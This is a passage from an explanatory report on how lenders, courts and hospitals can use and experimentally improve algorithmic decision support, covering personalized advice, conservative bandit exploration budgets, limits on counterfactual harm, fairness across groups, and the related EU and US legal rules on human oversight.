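The best form of advice may differ from person to person. In the loan experiment, men and women were about equally accurate without advice, but the message about 50 raised men's accuracy by 9.5 percentage points and women's by 2.6. Dreyfuss and Hoong used each specialist's past decisions to estimate that 55% of specialists would do best with a threshold of 50, 30% with 70 and 15% with 30. They predict from a simulation that personal thresholds would raise average accuracy by 2.5 points.

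*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents Modiste, a tool that learns such preferences while a person works. It treats the forms of support as the options in a contextual bandit, with the case as the context. For each new case, it estimates how likely this person is to make a mistake with each form of support, for example by averaging their results with that form on the most similar earlier cases. It then lowers the estimates for forms it has rarely tried on similar cases and picks the form with the lowest result. The person decides and learns the right answer, and Modiste updates its estimates.

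In simulations based on 20 real participants, personalizing support with Modiste clearly helped only people who needed different support for different kinds of case. On a picture task, the better version of Modiste brought these people within 8 percentage points of the lowest possible error rate, compared with 15 for a policy based on what suited most people. Modiste had no statistically significant advantage for people who did best with the same form of support in every case.

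Bhatt and colleagues then tested Modiste on 80 people. Thirty of them identified animals in pictures, either with no help, with an AI's prediction, or with a summary of other people's answers. The researchers had blurred or otherwise corrupted some pictures so that each kind of help worked well only for certain animals. The better version of Modiste had significantly lower error than all the alternatives, but only five people used each version, and the researchers had designed the task to reward personalization.

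The other 50 answered multiple-choice questions on four subjects, with or without answers from an early language model. Most people did better with the model, and Modiste only matched a policy of always showing the model's answers. Modiste did learn to hide answers to mathematics questions from some people who were good at mathematics. Language models are much stronger now, so hiding their answers would probably help on fewer questions.

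Modiste learned within 60 to 100 decisions because participants found out at once whether they were right, while loan officers often wait months to find out. The tool also treats a person's error rate with each form of support as fixed, although people learn. If someone misreads a score at first, Modiste may show it less often and fail to detect their later improvement. As in other bandit problems, the organization has to supply a short list of options, and Modiste can choose only from that list.

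### Responsibility and private information

Unlike hiding detail, restricting options can be criticized for taking control away from the person. According to *Human-controllable AI* (2025), a design that stops human decisions from taking effect undermines meaningful human control, and in high-risk tasks AI should only support a person who makes the final decision. For instance, a doctor who disagrees with a diagnostic program must be able to change the result. It also seems unfair to hold a judge responsible for a decision if a program ruled out the one the judge would have made.

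*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) answers part of this objection with an experiment in which 2,751 people labeled noisy pictures using lists of possible answers. People were more accurate when they had to choose from the list (the strict version) than when they could also pick another answer (the lenient version). Freedom to leave the list helps only people who can tell when the list lacks the right answer, and the participants evidently could not do this well enough.

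Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez add that a designer can control how often the list leaves out the right answer, but leaving it out less often makes the list longer and the choice harder. They also point out that aircraft already have automatic systems that prevent pilots from taking certain actions.

Strict lists also make it easier to learn how long the lists should be. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez assume that someone who picks the right answer from a list would also pick it from any shorter list that contains it, and that someone who fails would also fail with a longer one. Once the right answer is known, the algorithm can therefore infer from one decision what would have happened with several other lists. Opacity normally hides this kind of information, and having it leads to a much better regret bound than that of a standard bandit method.

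The reply is convincing for tasks like labeling pictures, where the person and the program have the same information, but much weaker for a judge who has heard evidence that the program never received. Higher average accuracy also does not settle who is responsible for an error. The comparison with aircraft only partly fits, because a pilot's limits can be based on well-understood physics, while a risk score is a prediction that may be wrong.

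A compromise is to let people choose a closed option if they record a reason. This lets them act on information the program lacks, but gives up some of the accuracy gained by strict lists. A lender that restricts which loan amounts its officers may offer could also lift the restriction for a small random share of applications. If officers often chose amounts that the program would have closed, and those loans did well, the lender would know that its restriction was too tight.

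## Keeping exploration safe, fair and lawful

A lender that lifts its own restrictions for a random share of applications is experimenting on its customers, and a court that did the same would be experimenting with people's freedom. Whether such an experiment is acceptable depends largely on what it leaves to chance and who bears the loss if it goes badly.

### What chance may decide

An institution learns the most by randomizing the decision itself. But because of selective labels, it gets informative outcomes only from people it releases or approves, so to improve its predictions it needs to release or approve some people it would normally detain or refuse. It would learn almost nothing by jailing or refusing people at random. A court that wants to know whether cash bail prevents misconduct is an exception, because it has to compare similar people with and without bail conditions that require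 cash.

Exploring only in this direction can still do harm. A person released at random may commit a crime against someone who never agreed to the risk, and a borrower who cannot repay ends up with a debt and a worse credit record.

| What chance decides | What the institution can learn | Who may be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| The decision itself | Outcomes for every kind of case, including those that everyone refuses | Crime victims, borrowers who cannot repay, the lender |
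| Whether the decision maker sees the advice | Whether the advice changes decisions and improves them | People who get a worse decision because of bad advice, or for lack of good advice |
| The decision, but only near the cut-off | Whether to move the cut-off a little | The same people as in the first row, with smaller expected losses |
| Who gets which version in a trial before deployment | How people use the program, and its early results | People who take part in the trial |

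Dane County used the second design, which is the easiest for a court to defend because the judge still makes every decision.

### Experimenting without consent

The Belmont Report, which a US government commission published in 1979, calls on researchers to obtain informed consent, weigh risks against benefits, and distribute both fairly. Medical researchers also rely on equipoise, the idea that doctors may assign treatments at random only when experts are unsure which is better.

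An institution's uncertainty does not justify imposing the worse outcome on someone at random, because that person still has a preference. A lender is in equipoise near its cut-off, where it expects to gain nothing either way, but the applicant wants the loan. Similarly, a defendant prefers going home to going to jail, however unsure the judge is. This objection is much weaker if randomization can only give people what they asked for.

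One argument for experimenting without consent is that chance already decides many cases. Where courts assign judges at random, release can depend on whether the defendant gets a lenient one. Deliberately randomizing between two accepted practices adds no new kind of risk, and it produces evidence. This is a good argument for randomizing whether judges see a score, but it does not justify releasing someone whom every judge would detain, because random assignment of judges never leads to that release.

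### A budget for exploration

Even an acceptable experiment can become too expensive. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to limit the total loss. In its example, a fictional company wants to test new versions of its website but can never afford to fall more than 10% below its present revenue. Standard bandit methods explore most at the start, so they could break this limit early.

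Let μ₀ be the average reward from the existing practice and α the share of it that the institution is willing to risk. After any number of cases t, the method must satisfy

total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t.

The amount by which the left side exceeds the right is the exploration budget. In each case, the algorithm, called Conservative UCB, does the following:

1. It picks the option with the highest upper confidence bound, as ordinary UCB does.
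2. It calculates a pessimistic total, valuing this option and all earlier trials of new options at the lower ends of their ranges.
3. If the pessimistic total still meets the limit, it tries the option.
4. Otherwise it uses the existing practice, which adds αμ₀ to the budget.

Suppose a hospital's usual treatment works for 50% of patients, and the hospital will accept at most 10% fewer successes. It needs an average of 0.45 successes per patient, so each patient who gets the usual treatment adds an expected surplus of 0.05 successes. A new treatment might never work, so the first trial could use up 0.45 of the surplus. The hospital therefore gives nine patients the usual treatment before it tries the new one on the tenth. Once the data show that the new treatment works at least 40% of the time, another trial uses up at most 0.05, and the hospital can alternate between the two treatments.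 If this lower bound rises above 45%, trials no longer use up the surplus.

The price of this safety is extra regret. With K new options and T cases, regret grows at most like

√(TKL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L is a logarithmic term. The first part is the usual bound for UCB, and the second comes from the limit. Halving α doubles the second part. With four new options, the hospital's values of α and μ₀, and a 1% risk of breaking the limit, the two parts are about 5,700 and 6,500 after 100,000 cases, ignoring constants. After ten million cases they are about 66,000 and 8,700. Safety is therefore relatively expensive for an institution with few cases, such as a county court.

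A simpler plan is to use the existing practice until the budget could cover the worst possible losses from exploration, and only then explore. This multiplies the whole regret bound by 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in the example. Wu and colleagues prove that no method can avoid the extra regret caused by the limit, apart from the logarithmic term, even if the limit applies only to the final total.

### What the budget leaves unprotected

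To use the method, an institution must know, or at least be able to measure, how well its existing practice performs. A lender can calculate its profits, but a court cannot count the people it detained unnecessarily, so it cannot tell when it has fallen 10% below its baseline. Knowing the baseline is also not enough, because, as *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) points out in extending the method to decisions that depend on the case, data from the existing practice may be informative about only some kinds of choice.

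The limit also applies to expected rewards, so bad luck can still push actual results below it. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to actual rewards, but assumes that the existing practice gives a known, constant reward. When each decision affects later ones, as with a borrower's repayment plan, the protection a limit gives also depends on which average it uses. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that a method can meet a limit on long-run averages and still perform quite poorly in practice.

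The most serious problem is that the budget protects the institution rather than the individual. In the hospital example, treating nine patients safely allows the hospital to take a risk with the tenth, but does not protect the tenth from that risk. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter limit, under which every choice must have an expected reward of at least the required share of the baseline. Under this limit, the hospital could not use the new treatment until other evidence showed that it works at least 45% of the time.

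### Limits on counterfactual harm

A limit on counterfactual harm also rules out this kind of trade between people. Straitouri and colleagues measure this harm by counting the decisions a person would have got right alone but gets wrong with the system. Errors that the system corrects do not reduce the count.

Suppose that, in 1,000 cases, program A corrects 50 of a doctor's errors and causes 10 new ones, while program B corrects 30 and causes none. Program A is better on average, with a net gain of 40 correct decisions compared with 30 for B. But A's harm rate is 1%, so a hospital with a limit of 0.5% would have to choose B.

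The definition of harm also affects when an institution, such as a hospital, can measure it. An earlier definition starts from decisions made with the system and compares them with what the person would have done without it, so the hospital has to use the system first and may hurt people in the process. Straitouri and colleagues start from decisions people made alone, which a hospital can find in old records.

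Exploration deliberately causes some counterfactual harm. Suppose a lender approves a random 2% of the applicants its officers would refuse, and 60% of those borrowers default. The experiment then replaces a correct refusal with a bad loan for 1.2% of the applicants the officers would refuse. The lender cannot know this figure beforehand, because nobody has seen refused applicants repay or default. It can start with a much smaller share and raise it if few borrowers default.

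Straitouri and colleagues treat all errors as equally harmful, which is reasonable for their image-labeling task. A court would have to give separate weights to an unnecessary night in jail, a missed hearing and a violent crime.

### Who pays for what everyone learns

Exploration can also be unfair to whole groups. In *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits*, Blanchard and Goyal (2025) cite a proof that standard algorithms can divide the burden of exploration between groups arbitrarily unfairly. They study groups that have different but overlapping sets of options and see one another's results, and they aim to minimize the regret of the worst-off group.

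Their algorithm, Col-UCB, first tries every option a minimum number of times. In each later round, it identifies the options that could still be the best for some group. It then divides the testing of these options among the groups so that the least-tested option gets as many trials as possible, while keeping each group's expected loss under a cap that shrinks as evidence accumulates. The worst-off group's regret is within a factor of about log²T of the lowest that any method can guarantee.

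How much groups gain from sharing results depends on how many options they have in common. If 25 groups all have the same options, each can have about a fifth of the regret it would have alone, but sharing is useless if they have no options in common. Blanchard and Goyal also give a bound of order T^(2/3)/N^(1/3) for cases where every subset of options has, on average, at least N groups per option that could help test them, and N is at least about √T. With 10,000 rounds and N = 100, this comes to 100, which is no better than a group with a few options could do alone, and halving it takes N = 800.

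Equalizing regret may not be fair, however, because regret measures each group's loss only against that group's own best option. Suppose a new drug appears to cure about half of patients. One group already has a drug that cures 80%, while the other group's best drug cures 50%. Each trial of the new drug means 0.3 fewer cures on average in the first group and no loss in the second, so Col-UCB would assign most of the trials to the second group.

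The defense is that these patients expect to lose nothing, and they gain the most if the drug cures 60%. But if it cures 85%, the first group also benefits, after taking almost none of the risk. The Belmont Report's principle of justice addresses this kind of arrangement, in which disadvantaged people take the risks of research that benefits others. A hospital could set a minimum share of trials for the better-off group, though fewer patients would be cured.

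The model also assumes that an option works equally well for every group. This is often false in lending, where repayment rates can differ, so data about one group may not help another. The harms and benefits of exploration then stay within the group but fall on different people, because early borrowers may default while later applicants get fairer decisions. Refusing to explore also harms groups with few past borrowers, whom a lender is most likely to underrate.

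### The EU's rules on oversight and learning

The EU's AI Act classifies programs that assess creditworthiness or help judges decide cases as high-risk. The Act exempts some preparatory tasks, but a system on its list of high-risk uses is always high-risk if it profiles people, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*, a law firm's copy of the text. A credit score profiles people, so a bank cannot avoid the classification by describing its score as preparation for an officer's decision.

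The main duties for these systems start on December 2, 2027. The EU postponed them through an amending regulation, which appeared in the Official Journal on July 24, 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The adopted text from the Council of the European Union (2026) covers systems already in use only if their design changes significantly after the duties start. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes. A private bank therefore has a reason to keep an old scoring system unchanged, even if a new one would learn better.

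The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires that people can understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse its output in any particular situation. A loan officer with the training and authority to overrule a score could meet this requirement and still make worse decisions than if they had simply followed the score, as most judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that by focusing on the companies that provide AI systems, the Act does not adequately address causes of over-reliance in design and the workplace.

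This right to overrule conflicts with some methods for safe learning. A program that completely blocks certain actions would be hard to reconcile with Article 14. So would random approvals that officers may not refuse, although such approvals give the cleanest data. Article 14 requires these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate", which is open to interpretation. It is safer to let officers refuse a random approval, as the South African lender did, and to log each refusal, although the lender then needs more cases.

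By contrast, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. Human review alone cannot satisfy this rule, because loan officers' decisions also determine which repayment data the program gets. Random approvals are one of the few measures that address the cause of this problem, though Article 15 does not mention them.

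It is less clear which systems "continue to learn". A program that updates itself after each case obviously does. A bank that refits its model once a year could argue that each version is fixed, but the same feedback loop exists because each version's decisions affect the data used to fit the next.

### When a score is already the decision

A separate EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right, with narrow exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. Banks could once argue that a credit score from an outside agency was not such a decision, because the bank made the decision later.

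The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument on December 7, 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen*, a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, the court noted that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's reasoning that counting only the bank's final step as a decision would leave a gap in people's legal protection.

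A decision therefore does not become a human one just because an officer signs whatever the score suggests. But an officer who usually agrees with the score may not be relying on it, since the officer might have refused the same people anyway. A bank could test this by hiding the score for a random share of applications. In Dane County, the judge's decisions matched the formula's recommendation nearly as often when the judge had not seen it, so most of the agreement did not come from the advice. Similar results at a bank would be good evidence that its officers do not rely heavily on the score, while a sharp fall in refusals of low scorers once the score was hidden would be evidence that they do.

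This part of the GDPR could still change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, including changes to the rule on automated decisions. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights organization EDRi, reports that a draft compromise among EU governments appears to drop those changes. Negotiations were continuing in July 2026, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026).

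### Trials before deployment in the EU

The AI Act also has a procedure for testing high-risk systems on real cases before they go on sale or into use. The measures to support innovation, which include this procedure, have applied since August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The conditions, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, include these:

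- A national authority approves the test plan. Silence for 30 days counts as approval, unless national law does not provide for tacit approval.
- Participants give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without a reason.
- The test lasts at most six months, with one possible extension of six months.
- People can effectively reverse and disregard the system's outputs.

These conditions protect participants well but limit what can be learned from a test. A year is long enough to see whether people repay a one-month loan, but not a mortgage. Volunteers may also differ from other applicants. Participants who withdraw may ask to have their data deleted. If borrowers who are struggling to repay do this more often than others, the loans will look safer than they are.

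Exploration raises a harder problem in courts, because reversing a recommendation cannot undo a night already spent in jail, and people who hope to be released can hardly consent freely. In law enforcement, a test may go ahead without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. But the test must then have no negative effect on the people involved, which rules out any random draw that could lead to detention.

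Article 60 covers only the period before deployment, so it does not authorize the continual exploration a learning system needs afterwards. A bank that wants to keep exploring must ensure that its random approvals comply with the ordinary rules on oversight, data protection and credit.

### Sentencing and credit in the United States

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court limited how judges may use risk scores in sentencing. Eric Loomis objected that the judge who sentenced him had considered a score from COMPAS, a commercial program whose maker keeps its formula secret. The court allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A judge who considers a score must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Any report containing a score must also include a warning to the judge about the score's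 weaknesses, including the secret formula and the concern that the program may rate minority offenders as riskier than they are.

*Loomis* sets a weaker test of human control than the SCHUFA case. The European court looked at what usually happens after a low score, while the *Loomis* test relies on the reasons a judge gives. A judge can sincerely cite the seriousness of the crime and the offender's record and still have chosen a longer sentence because of the score. Detecting this would require comparing the sentences with those in similar cases where judges did not see the score.

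The warnings must also mention that such tools need to be constantly monitored and adjusted as populations change. This requires new data on reoffending, which courts can get only for people who are not in custody. *Loomis* does not specify how courts should obtain these data, and it does not support sentencing anyone at random.

The main US law on credit is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, with its Regulation B. The two requirements that matter most for exploration are that a lender generally may not consider race, sex or certain other characteristics, and that it must give refused applicants the specific main reasons for the refusal. Both apply whether a person or a program decides, so adding a human reviewer does not satisfy either one. Telling applicants that their score was too low is not enough, and an officer who does not know what lowered the score cannot give a more specific reason.

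The ban on using race limits how a lender can explore. Without race and gender as inputs, Li and colleagues' exploring model selected far fewer Black and Hispanic people. A US lender would generally have to use this version, which could give exploration bonuses only for things like an unusual credit history.

The duty to give reasons is easier to meet with random approvals than with random refusals. If a lender approves a few applicants at random from those below its cut-off, it still refuses the others for the usual reasons, such as missed payments or high debts, and can tell them so. If it refused a qualified applicant at random, the only honest reason it could give would be the random draw.
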